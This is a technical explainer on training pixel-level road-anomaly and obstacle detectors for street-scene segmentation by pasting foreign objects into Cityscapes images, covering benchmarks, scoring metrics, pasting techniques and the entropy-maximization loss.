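# Training road-anomaly detectors with synthetic objects pasted into street scenes

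## The task: finding unknown objects in a segmented street scene

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image one class from a fixed list. For images from a car's camera, the classes might include road, car and person. Engineers fix the list before training, but streets also contain objects that are not on it, such as a fallen crate, a moose or a sofa. Anomaly segmentation marks the pixels of such objects as unknown. One widely used way to train a network for this is to cut objects out of unrelated photo collections, paste them into street scenes and teach the network to flag the pasted pixels.

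Objects on the road are a common cause of accidents. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, cite 25,000 crashes a year from road debris in the United States, a figure reported in 2004, and about 150 deaths in 2011 in accidents involving lost hazardous cargo. They add that even experienced drivers find small debris hard to spot.

### Why a fixed class list fails on unknown objects

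For every pixel, a segmentation network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}},$$

and the pixel gets the class with the highest one. The probabilities add up to one over the $K$ listed classes. Nothing is left over for "something else", so a crate has to come out as road, car, wall or whichever other class happens to score highest.

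Segmentation models often give unknown objects a wrong label with high confidence, so a low top probability is not a reliable way to detect them. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene containing a tiger, which a leading segmentation model of the time labelled "person" with high confidence. Part of the cause is the softmax formula, which depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them does not change the probabilities. With 19 classes, a logit of 6 for person and 0 for each of the others gives person a probability of about 96%. If every logit falls by 5, person still gets about 96%, although the network's response to every class has become much weaker.

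The networks themselves add to the problem. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that networks built from ReLU units, a standard component that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero, almost always make high-confidence predictions far from their training data. There is therefore no general guarantee that a network will be less confident when it sees something unfamiliar. The result does not settle what happens on a road, because a crate on asphalt may not be "far" from the training data in that sense.

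Networks can also have low confidence where nothing is wrong. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found that a score based on the top softmax probability raises false alarms along the borders between classes, and a street image has many such borders. They suggested using the largest logit instead. It can stay high at a border even when the probability splits between the two classes, so it produces fewer false alarms there, though still many. In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) wrote that the regions of a driving scene where a network is uncertain tend not to be the ones that contain unknown objects.

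### Anomalies and obstacles

Scoring a detector requires a precise definition of "unknown object". *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark used in much later work, gives two. An anomaly is an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. A car in a colour missing from that data does not count, because it still fits the car class. An obstacle is anything on the drivable road surface that is not road, whether or not its class is known.

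A cow in a meadow beside the road is therefore an anomaly but not an obstacle. A bicycle lying in the lane is an obstacle but not an anomaly, since bicycles are on the usual class list. A crate in the lane is both. The second definition exists partly because the first is unclear in some cases, such as whether a rickshaw counts as a car, and partly because a vehicle needs a clear road regardless of what kind of object is in its way.

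The anomaly and obstacle tasks overlap more in the test data than their definitions suggest. For their obstacle images, Chan and colleagues chose only objects that also qualify as anomalies. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that most images in anomaly datasets show the object within the drivable area, so they can also serve as obstacle tests. In practice, the main difference is that an anomaly test also counts false alarms on the background, such as a house or a tree, whereas an obstacle test scores only the road surface and the things on it.

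Papers differ in what they call an anomaly. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reserves "anomaly" for a rare example within the known distribution, such as an odd type of vehicle, and calls an object from an unknown category "out-of-distribution". This is nearly the reverse of the benchmark's usage.

### Outlier exposure

If ordinary training leaves the response to strange inputs to chance, one can train that response directly. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. They took a trained classifier $f$, added a large auxiliary collection of unrelated images, and continued training to minimise

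$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\big].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on familiar images. The second is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's output on an auxiliary image, which is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments. The auxiliary images and the test outliers came from separate datasets, so that a detector could not score well by memorising the outliers. With a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this training cut the share of normal images falsely flagged from 34.9% to 9.5%, measured at the threshold where the detector caught 95% of the outliers. It also helped with inputs quite unlike the auxiliary images. For example,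 a house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs could then detect emojis. Images distorted with noise were useless as auxiliary outliers, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Pasted objects could fail in the same way if pasting leaves a pattern of its own. In segmentation, the same method is applied to each pixel. The auxiliary outliers commonly come from COCO or a similar collection, either as cut-out objects pasted into street scenes or as complete images.

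### The training images

The usual source of familiar street scenes is Cityscapes, introduced in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016). The team drove through 50 cities, most of them in Germany, and selected 5,000 frames for fine labelling, which took more than an hour and a half per image. They split these frames into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. They defined 30 classes and dropped the rarest from the evaluation, leaving 19: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. Annotators could mark an unclear region as void, a label that training and evaluation both ignore.

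The standard measure of accuracy on the known classes is mean intersection over union (mIoU). It is the average over classes of TP/(TP+FP+FN), where TP is the number of pixels correctly given the class, FP is the number wrongly given it, and FN is the number of pixels of that class that the network missed, all counted over the whole test set. Papers on anomaly detection also report mIoU because retraining a network to flag unknown objects can make it less accurate on the known classes.

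Cordts and colleagues recorded Cityscapes in spring, summer and autumn and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. A snowy road is therefore unfamiliar to a network trained on Cityscapes, even when the road is empty. A change in camera, place, weather or road surface is called domain shift, and a detector can easily mistake it for an unknown object.

The pasted objects come mainly from COCO, a collection of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes with 2.5 million labelled objects of 91 types (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014, *Microsoft COCO*). Each object is outlined individually, so a short program can cut it out. COCO also contains cars and people, which should not be labelled as unknown. For the entropy-based training method in their benchmark, Chan and colleagues therefore used only COCO images showing none of the Cityscapes classes.

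### The test sets

LostAndFound is the oldest of the road sets. Pinggera and colleagues put objects on real streets and filmed them from a moving car with a stereo camera, in 13 locations with challenges such as uneven roads and strong changes of light. They recorded 112 sequences with 37 types of obstacle and labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all. They excluded objects less than 5 cm high from their results because they considered them harmless. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) places the recordings around Stuttgart and counts 42 object types, including humans. The labels treat children and bicycles as hazards to find, which is a problem because a network trained on Cityscapes has learned both as ordinary classes. Chan and colleagues removed the frames containing them, along with faulty labels, from the test set to make LostAndFound-NoKnown,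 which has 1,043 images with 1,709 separate labelled regions. It has the same camera setup as Cityscapes, so domain shift is small.

Fishyscapes consists of several sets, two of which recur in the literature. For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues pasted objects from Pascal VOC, a general photo collection, into Cityscapes validation images. They used only object classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as aeroplane, boat, cow and sofa. They chose size and position at random, but made mammals more likely to appear in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. They also added synthetic fog to some images to prevent cheating by comparison with the Cityscapes originals. The set has 30 public validation images and 1,000 hidden test images.

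Fishyscapes LostAndFound has real objects instead of pasted ones. The Fishyscapes team took LostAndFound frames, dropped the sequences in which the hazard is a child or a bike, and labelled the rest of the scene, since the original annotations cover only the obstacles and, roughly, the road. This gave 100 validation and 275 test images. Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes Static out of their comparison because its images are made in much the same way as the training images of methods that use pasted objects, so a high score may come from recognising the pasting.

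Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetHazards to include many different objects without pasting. They placed 250 three-dimensional models in the CARLA driving simulator and rendered each scene afresh, so the lighting on a foreign object matches the rest of the scene. The models include kangaroos, pirate ships and grandfather clocks, and their sizes and positions may be unrealistic. Three simulated towns supply 5,125 training images, a fourth supplies 1,031 for validation, and two more supply the 1,500 test images with anomalies. A detector for this set has to learn from the simulated towns and their 12 classes, so its scores are weak evidence of how networks trained on Cityscapes would perform on real roads.

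Lis and colleagues collected photographs from the web for variety. Their Road Anomaly set has 60 images of animals, rocks, lost tyres, trash cans and construction equipment on or near roads, at 1280×720 pixels, with hand-drawn outlines. Chan and colleagues extended it into RoadAnomaly21, the anomaly half of SegmentMeIfYouCan. They removed poor images and labelling mistakes and added 68 new photographs and a void label, which resulted in 100 images with 26 types of object. The two sets overlap, but their scores are not interchangeable.

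RoadObstacle21 is the benchmark's other test set. It has 327 images from Switzerland and Germany, 222 of them new and 105 from an earlier project. They show 31 types of object, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on asphalt, gravel, brick or wet road, sometimes at night or in snow. A further 85 images show night scenes and extreme weather such as snowstorms. Chan and colleagues left these out of their main results because the domain shift is so large. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) later outlined each object individually for *OoDIS*. They used 412 RoadObstacle21 images, which matches the 327 and 85 combined. The labels of both SegmentMeIfYouCan test sets are secret, so researchers submit their predictions to a server.

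The sets differ greatly in how much of the picture the objects fill. In the table below, a component is a connected group of pixels with the same label.

| Test set | Images | Objects | Anomalous pixels | Average component, as share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | real, placed on the road | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | pasted | about 2.5% | – |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound (validation) | 100 | real, placed on the road | 0.23% | 0.13% |
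| StreetHazards | 1,500 | rendered 3D models | – | – |
| Road Anomaly | 60 | real, web photographs | – | – |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | real, web photographs | 13.83% | 4.12% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | real, placed on the road | 0.12% | 0.10% |

RoadAnomaly21 has 262 components, ranging in size from 122 to 883,319 pixels. RoadObstacle21 has 388, ranging from 18 pixels (a distant speck) to 77,435. The collection covers weather least, and *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced a newer benchmark, ComsAmy, largely to cover it.

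### How to score a detector

A detector gives each pixel an anomaly score, a number that is higher the less the pixel looks like any known class. One then picks a threshold $\delta$ and flags every pixel above it. Write $Y$ for the truly anomalous pixels, $N$ for the normal ones and $\hat Y(\delta)$ for the flagged ones, leaving void pixels out of all three. Then

$$\text{precision}(\delta)=\frac{|Y\cap\hat Y(\delta)|}{|\hat Y(\delta)|},\qquad \text{recall}(\delta)=\frac{|Y\cap\hat Y(\delta)|}{|Y|}.$$

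Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels caught. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision (AP, which some papers call AUPRC) sums up the whole trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall:

$$\text{AP}\approx\int \text{precision}\; d(\text{recall}).$$

A detector that scores pixels at random has an average precision (AP) equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is 0.3% on the Fishyscapes LostAndFound test images. Treating a low top softmax probability as a sign of an anomaly gives an AP of 1.8% on the same images.

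The second pixel measure looks at one demanding threshold. Choose $\delta'$ so that recall is 95%, and ask what share of the normal pixels the detector flags by mistake:

$$\text{FPR}_{95}=\frac{|\hat Y(\delta')\cap N|}{|N|},\qquad \text{recall}(\delta')=0.95.$$

Small values of FPR95 can flatter a detector. In RoadObstacle21, 0.12% of all pixels are obstacle and 39.08% are road, with the rest void. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the obstacle pixels at a false positive rate of 1%, which sounds excellent. Out of every million pixels, it correctly flags 1,140 of the 1,200 obstacle pixels. It also flags 1% of the 390,800 road pixels, or 3,908. Precision is therefore

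$$\frac{1{,}140}{1{,}140+3{,}908}\approx 23\%,$$

and more than three in four flagged pixels are plain road. To bring precision up to one half at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.3%.

The same two rates would give very different precision on other test sets. LostAndFound-NoKnown has the same share of obstacle pixels but only 15.31% labelled road, so precision would be about 43%. On RoadAnomaly21, which contains large animals and vehicles, it would be 94%. A difference in AP between two test sets may therefore come from their proportions of anomalous and normal pixels, and AP is safest for comparing detectors on the same images.

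Pixel measures also let big objects drown out small ones. A detector could miss dozens of distant crates and make up for it with one nearby elephant. Chan and colleagues therefore also count components, treating two pixels as connected if they touch at a side or a corner. For a true component $k$, let $\hat K(k)$ be all the predicted components that touch it, taken together, and let $A(k)$ be the pixels of all other true components. The adjusted intersection over union is

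$$\text{sIoU}(k)=\frac{|k\cap\hat K(k)|}{|(k\cup\hat K(k))\setminus A(k)|}.$$

Removing $A(k)$ means that a prediction covering two neighbouring objects in one blob loses nothing for having merged them. For a predicted component $\hat k$, the positive predictive value is the share of its pixels that fall on any true component, the union of which is $K(\hat k)$:

$$\text{PPV}(\hat k)=\frac{|\hat k\cap K(\hat k)|}{|\hat k|}.$$

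With a threshold $\tau$, a true component counts as found (TP) if its sIoU exceeds $\tau$ and as missed (FN) otherwise. A predicted component is a false alarm (FP) if its PPV is $\tau$ or less. The three counts combine into

$$F_1(\tau)=\frac{2\,\text{TP}(\tau)}{2\,\text{TP}(\tau)+\text{FN}(\tau)+\text{FP}(\tau)}.$$

Suppose two crates lie side by side, one of 100 pixels and one of 70, and the detector marks a single blob covering 80 pixels of the first, 60 of the second and 40 of road. Ordinary intersection over union for the first crate is 80/200, or 0.40. Its sIoU is 80/140, about 0.57, because sIoU excludes the 60 pixels on the second crate from the denominator. The second crate has an sIoU of 60/110, about 0.55, and the blob has a PPV of 140/180, about 0.78. At $\tau=0.5$ the detector has found both crates with no false alarm, so $F_1$ is 1, but at $\tau=0.6$ it has missed both, so $F_1$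 is 0.

Because $F_1$ depends heavily on $\tau$, the benchmark averages it over eleven values of $\tau$ from 0.25 to 0.75. It also needs a pixel threshold to turn scores into components. By default it uses the threshold with the best pixel-level $F_1$, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and then deletes predicted components smaller than 500 pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and 50 pixels in RoadObstacle21. Researchers may instead submit masks made with their own method.

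## How synthetic anomalies are put into training images

An early approach was to train on whole foreign photographs, without pasting anything. In *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation*, Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018) trained a network to classify pixels as normal or foreign. They labelled all pixels in driving photographs as normal and all pixels in images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, as foreign, so the network learned to tell whole images apart. The driving photographs came from Vistas, whose 18,000 training images vary more in place, weather and camera than those of Cityscapes. On test images from WildDash, a benchmark that mixes difficult driving scenes with indoor photographs and other unrelated pictures, the network reached an AP of 89.2%, compared with 10.1% for the top softmax probability of a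 segmentation network trained on Cityscapes.

The network had never seen a border between normal and foreign content in training, and it failed when both appeared in the same image. When the team pasted animals from Pascal VOC into Vistas validation images, AP was 13.1% for animals covering at least a tenth of the picture and 2.4% for a set with smaller ones. After the team pasted ImageNet patches into the driving images and trained again, AP on these two sets rose to 87.9% and 78.6%. On eight Vistas images with real animals, AP rose from 2.4% to 25.6%. Part of that gain may have come from removing driving images with animals from the second network's training data, since the first network had learned such animals as normal.

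Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison a year later in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (2019). They kept the network and both image collections the same and changed only the pasting. Average precision on WildDash scenes with pasted animals rose from 2.9% to 46.0%.

### Choosing the foreign images

The foreign collection should be far more varied than street scenes, but it will then also contain things found in streets. ImageNet has classes such as cab and streetcar, and many of its other photographs have buildings and vegetation in the background. Labelling all of this as foreign teaches the network that some cars and trees are unknown.

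Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021), in *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*, reduced the effect of cars wrongly labelled "foreign" in two ways. They used only the 544,546 ImageNet images in which annotators had drawn a box around the main object, and they ignored everything outside the box. They also filled each training batch with roughly equal numbers of driving and foreign images. The team estimated in 2018 that cars appear in only about one ImageNet image in a hundred, whereas almost every driving image contains one. The network therefore trains on many more car pixels labelled "car" than "foreign", and the wrong labels have little influence.

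In their 2019 experiments, Bevandić and colleagues compared pasting whole ImageNet pictures, shrunk to patch size, with pasting only the boxed objects. Using the boxes raised mIoU on the known classes from 43.7% to 47.2%, but raised AP for detecting unknown objects only from 46.0% to 46.8%.

An obstacle detector can be trained without photographs from outside the street-scene dataset. In *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) cut people, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights out of Cityscapes images and pasted them onto the road in other Cityscapes images. Their detector repaints patches of road using the surrounding surface, and a network compares the original with the repainted image to find objects that have disappeared. Even a pasted pedestrian is correctly labelled an "obstacle", because the detector only has to separate the road from things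 on it.

The choice of source can also inflate test scores. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2023), in *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data*, warn that some pasted objects may be related to the anomalies in the test set. They trained one detector on StreetHazards scenes with objects from ADE20K, another collection of outlined photographs, and a similar detector with patches from a generative network. AP was 23.8% with the real objects and 16.7% with the generated patches. The gap might exist because the real objects resemble the test anomalies, or because real objects are better training material.

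### Two heads and two label maps

The 2021 network computes one set of image features and passes it to two output layers, or heads. One head gives each pixel a probability for every known class, and the other gives the probability that the pixel is an outlier. Each training image therefore needs two label maps. The map $y$ holds the known class of each pixel, and the map $o$ is 1 on foreign pixels and 0 on normal ones. For an image $x$ with pixels $(i,j)$, the losses are

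$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}=-\sum_{ij}[o_{ij}=0]\,\log P(Y_{ij}=y_{ij}\mid x),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{od}}=-\sum_{ij}\log P(O_{ij}=o_{ij}\mid x).$$

The bracket equals 1 on normal pixels and 0 on foreign ones, so pasted content never enters the classification loss. A tree mislabelled as foreign can mislead the outlier head, but it affects the class head only through the features they share. The full loss is

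$$\mathcal{L}=0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+0.12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{od}}+0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the auxiliary term trains the network to predict the mix of classes in coarser blocks of the image. The batches also contain foreign images that stand alone. The classification loss skips these entirely, and the outlier loss counts only the pixels inside the box. At test time, any pixel with an outlier probability above 0.5 becomes "unknown", whatever the class head predicts.

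Bevandić and colleagues compared this design with several others on WildDash scenes, again with pasted animals. They averaged AP over 50 random rounds of pasting.

| Network output | Outlier training | AP (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | none | 5.0 ± 0.5 | 50.6 |
| Two heads | whole images | 3.5 ± 0.6 | 46.3 |
| Two heads | pasted patches | 34.9 ± 6.8 | 47.9 |
| Known classes, with even probabilities on outliers | pasted patches | 33.8 ± 5.1 | 47.8 |
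| Known classes plus one outlier class | pasted patches | 25.6 ± 5.5 | 46.2 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | pasted patches | 49.1 ± 5.6 | 43.4 |

Every network trained on outliers lost accuracy on the known classes, and the one with the highest AP lost the most. The two-head network and the one trained towards even probabilities have scores too close to rank. Training towards even probabilities produces false alarms along the borders between known classes. The two-head network is more sensitive to domain shift, and it tends to mark everything as unknown in overexposed or distorted images. Sharing features with the class head helps, since a network trained only to detect outliers reached just 15.0%.

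### Patch size

By default, the team shrank each foreign patch to 5% of the driving image. Real obstacles in the Fishyscapes LostAndFound validation images cover 0.13% of the image on average, so the training patches were nearly forty times as large. The team then trained a network with random patch sizes between 0.1% and 10% of the image. The table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent.

| Patches and score | LostAndFound validation | LostAndFound test | Fishyscapes Static test |
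|---|---|---|---|
| 5% patches, outlier probability | 25.4 / 90.0 | 15.7 / 76.9 | 82.9 / 5.1 |
| 0.1–10% patches, outlier probability | 36.9 / 20.0 | 21.2 / 36.9 | 86.2 / 2.4 |
| 0.1–10% patches, combined score | 45.7 / 24.0 | 30.9 / 22.2 | 84.0 / 10.3 |

Varying the patch size made the largest difference to FPR95, which depends on the objects that are hardest to find. With 5% patches, the detector had to flag nine-tenths of the normal pixels in the validation images to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels.

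Small objects remained difficult, partly because the network predicts at a quarter of the input resolution in each direction. An obstacle 12 pixels wide is only three predictions wide. The combined score in the last row compensates by multiplying the outlier probability by one minus the top class probability:

$$s_{ij}=P(O_{ij}=1\mid x)\,\bigl(1-\max_c P(Y_{ij}=c\mid x)\bigr).$$

The second factor, the uncertainty of the class probabilities, is high along edges, and most of a small object's pixels lie near its edge. Class probabilities are also uncertain at borders between known classes, but the outlier head's output is low there, which keeps the product low. Inside a large object, the class head may assign a high probability to a wrong class. This would make the second factor low and may explain why FPR95 on Fishyscapes Static rose from 2.4% to 10.3%.

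### AnomalyMix

AnomalyMix cuts an object out of a COCO image along its mask, may transform it, and pastes it somewhere in a Cityscapes training image. A rectangular patch would also include some of the object's old background. Later detectors have reused the method, which Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced with their detector PEBAL in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*. They randomly selected 297 COCO images from those that contain neither Cityscapes classes nor the objects in their validation and test sets. There are 19 known classes, so the pixels covered by a pasted object get label 20. If a sofa is pasted onto the road, for example, the pixels it covers change from "road" to 20, and all other pixels keep their labels. Objects, transformations and positions can be combined freely, so a few hundred photographs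 yield a practically unlimited number of training images.

Tian and colleagues give two reasons for not training on whole COCO images. Such an image usually contains only anomalous pixels, so the part of the loss meant for outliers has just one class to learn from, which makes training unstable. The image also lacks the road, buildings and cars that normally surround an anomaly, and training without that context can make the network worse at the known classes.

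Their experiments do not test either reason separately. When they measured what each part of PEBAL contributed, they used AnomalyMix in every version, so the results do not show how much the pasting added. The two-head experiments offer some support on context, since pasting raised mIoU from 46.3% to 47.9%, though this gain was small compared with its effect on AP. The variety of objects seems to matter less than their presence, because PEBAL's scores changed little when Tian and colleagues used far fewer COCO classes.

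Methods also differ in the proportion of training images they alter. Bevandić and colleagues filled about half of each batch with foreign images. Tian and colleagues object that large amounts of outlier data can bias a network towards the anomaly class, since real anomalies are rare. *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* (Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues, 2023), which builds on AnomalyMix, sets the probability of mixing in an object to 0.1.

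### Scale and position on the road

Random pasting can make a distant crate as big as a bus or a crate beside the bonnet tiny. Lis and colleagues (2020) kept pasted objects between 10 and 150 pixels in size and placed them on drivable ground, but did not adjust their size for distance. *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the size using a perspective map, which stores for every image position the width in pixels of a one-metre object standing there.

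The map follows from the geometry of the camera. An object one metre wide at depth $z$ appears $f/z$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If the road is flat, the camera's height $H$ and pitch angle $\theta$ fix the depth of every road point, and the width becomes

$$P(u,v)=\frac{\cos\theta}{H}\,\bigl(f\tan\theta-v\bigr).$$

Here $u$ is the horizontal position, which has no effect, and $v$ is the height above the image centre, negative below it. The horizon lies at $v=f\tan\theta$, so apparent size grows in proportion to the distance below it.

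For RoadObstacle21, the team assumed a camera height of 1.5 m and a focal length of 2,265 pixels. If the camera is level, one metre of road is 200 pixels wide and about 11 m away at 300 pixels below the horizon. At 30 pixels below the horizon, it is 20 pixels wide and about 113 m away. A 40 cm crate at the farther point is therefore 8 pixels wide, the same as a 4 cm leaf at the nearer one. Pixel size distinguishes the two only when combined with position in the image.

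To place objects, the program lays a grid over the road surface, with points 3.5 m apart along the road and 1 m apart across it. It shifts each point randomly, with a standard deviation of half a metre, and puts objects at randomly selected points. The simulated objects are between 0.25 and 0.55 m in size. At the near point in the example, the program searches for a cut-out of 50 to 110 pixels, and at the far point for one of 5 to 11 pixels. It never rescales a cut-out, which avoids scaling artefacts. A car photographed far away can therefore be pasted nearby as a box-sized object.

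The team compared this procedure with uniform pasting, which spreads objects of all sizes evenly over the image. The detector was otherwise the same in both cases, with the perspective map as an extra input. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Pasting | RoadObstacle21 mean F1 | RoadObstacle21 AP | LostAndFound-NoKnown mean F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 56.1 | 77.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
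| By perspective | 67.1 | 75.2 | 68.6 | 87.4 |

Object-level F1 rose substantially on both sets, while pixel AP fell slightly on RoadObstacle21 and rose on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Lis and colleagues observed that networks trained with uniform pasting often cover more of a large object but miss small ones and produce small false alarms. On RoadObstacle21, perspective-aware pasting and the map together removed many of the false alarms close to the car, where leaves and wet patches look like distant obstacles, and slightly increased the number of obstacles found. Perspective-aware pasting also raised F1 on RoadObstacle21 from 43.7 to 52.5 in a detector without the map, although those results varied by six or seven points between runs.

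The benefit depends partly on the physical size of the pasted objects. On the LostAndFound training images, which the team used for tuning, F1 was 66.1 with objects of 0.1 to 0.3 m and 50.3 with objects of 0.75 to 1.25 m. On the RoadObstacle21 validation images, the best range was 0.5 to 0.9 m. The team chose a compromise between these two sets of known obstacles, so detection may improve less for obstacles of a very different size.

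### Shortcuts in pasted images

A pasted object differs from its surroundings in ways unrelated to the kind of object it is. Its outline is unnaturally sharp, its lighting, colour and noise come from another camera's image, and its size or position may be impossible. A network can lower its training loss by detecting any of these differences, but a real object on the road, such as a crate, won't have them.

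In 2018, Bevandić and colleagues tested whether a detector responds to the pasting itself by pasting known objects, such as cars, into driving scenes. A detector of unfamiliar objects should ignore them, so a high AP is a bad sign here. For objects moved within the same Vistas image, AP was 3.6% after training on whole images and 19.7% after training with pasted patches. Camera and light match in this test, so the network must have responded to the cut edge or the odd position. For Vistas objects pasted into Cityscapes images, the same change in training raised AP from 9.1% to 34.1%. The team concluded that recognising the pasting explains part of the network's success on pasted animals. It probably does not explain all of it, since AP on those animals was around 80% or higher, though the sets differ in how much of the image the objects fill.

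Another network in the same test was trained on whole Cityscapes and ImageNet images, without any pasted edges. It still reached 45.5% on Vistas objects in Cityscapes scenes. Differences between cameras can therefore be enough to reveal a pasted object, and smoothing its outline would not remove those differences.

Sharp edges can also cause false alarms elsewhere in the image. Lis and colleagues reported that pasted outlines made their network oversensitive to fine texture, so it flagged road surfaces rougher than those in Cityscapes. They blurred the images and added noise at two scales during training. On their own photographs of varied roads in daylight, leaving out the noise lowered AP from 84.7% to 77.7% and raised FPR95 from 2.3% to 14.8%. Leaving out the blur lowered AP to 80.5%. Neither step made much difference on the smoother roads of Fishyscapes LostAndFound, and both worsened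 results in snowfall. The experiment does not show that the pasted edges were the cause, because noise also makes smooth training roads look more like rough ones.

In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) directly compared edge treatments on a related task, finding particular grocery products in kitchen photographs. They trained a detector on pasted products and tested it on real scenes. Mean average precision for bounding boxes was 65.9% with plain pasting, 68.9% with blurred edges, and 58.4% with Poisson blending alone, which smooths the edge and also changes the object's lighting. The best treatment, at 73.7%, was to produce the same scene several times with the same object in the same place and vary only the blending. Because the edge changes while the correct answer stays the same, the edge becomes a poor clue. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with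 Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) also reports the best results from combining blending methods, and the worst from plain pasting.

Anomaly detectors are more vulnerable than product detectors to the shortcut of recognizing pasted objects by their cut edges. A cut edge shows that a product is present but not which one, so a product detector still has to learn what the products look like. When a program pastes only foreign objects into street scenes, the edge alone is enough to identify an anomaly in the training images.

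To reduce differences in light and colour, Zhang and colleagues changed the style of COCO objects before pasting them. Their image generator, trained on Cityscapes, combines the content of one picture with the style of another. They then fine-tuned the last layer of a segmentation network on the altered objects and tested it on the real obstacles of Fishyscapes LostAndFound. With an energy-based anomaly score, style alignment raised AP from 52.3% to 69.9% and lowered FPR95 from 11.9% to 8.4%. Across five scores, AP rose by between 16 and 21 points. This is strong evidence that the mismatch between COCO and Cityscapes images weakens training on pasted objects. It does not show which part of the mismatch matters most, because the generator redraws the whole object and may change its sharpness and fine detail along with its colours.

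## Training for uncertainty on outlier images, then filtering false alarms

A network can also learn from whole outlier images instead of pasted objects. In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) took a network already trained on Cityscapes and continued training it on a mixture of street scenes and whole COCO images. On the COCO images, the training pushed the network towards giving every known class the same probability, so that high uncertainty could serve as the anomaly score. The network can also be uncertain about plain road, so a small statistical model then removes flagged regions that look like false alarms. Some later papers, including the PEBAL paper, call this method Meta-OoD (OoD stands for "out-of-distribution").

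### The loss

The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_q$ at a pixel,

$$H(p)=-\sum_{j=1}^{q}p_j\log p_j,$$

where $q=19$ for Cityscapes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. Training does not use $H$ directly. It minimises

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\log p_j(x')\Big].$$

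The first term is the ordinary classification loss on street scenes. The second is the outlier loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used for classifiers of whole images, but computed at each pixel.

The outlier term is smallest when all 19 classes are equally likely. The logarithm is a concave function, so an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The probabilities add up to one, so their average is $1/q$, and

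$$-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j}\log p_j\;\ge\;-\log\Big(\frac{1}{q}\sum_j p_j\Big)=\log q,$$

with equality only when every $p_j$ is $1/q$. The same inequality gives the entropy an upper limit:

$$H(p)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{1}{p_j}\;\le\;\log\sum_j p_j\cdot\frac{1}{p_j}=\log q.$$

The loss therefore reaches its minimum at the point where the entropy reaches its maximum. Both then equal $\log 19$, or about 2.94.

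Away from that point the two behave differently. In the earlier example of a pixel with a logit of 6 for person and 0 for each other class, the entropy is 0.30 and the outlier loss is 5.73. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is $p_j-1/q$, or about 0.90 for person and −0.05 for each other class, so a training step lowers the person logit and raises the rest. This gradient is largest for confident mistakes. Maximising the entropy directly would also lower the person logit, but with a gradient of only 0.25, which shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more certain.

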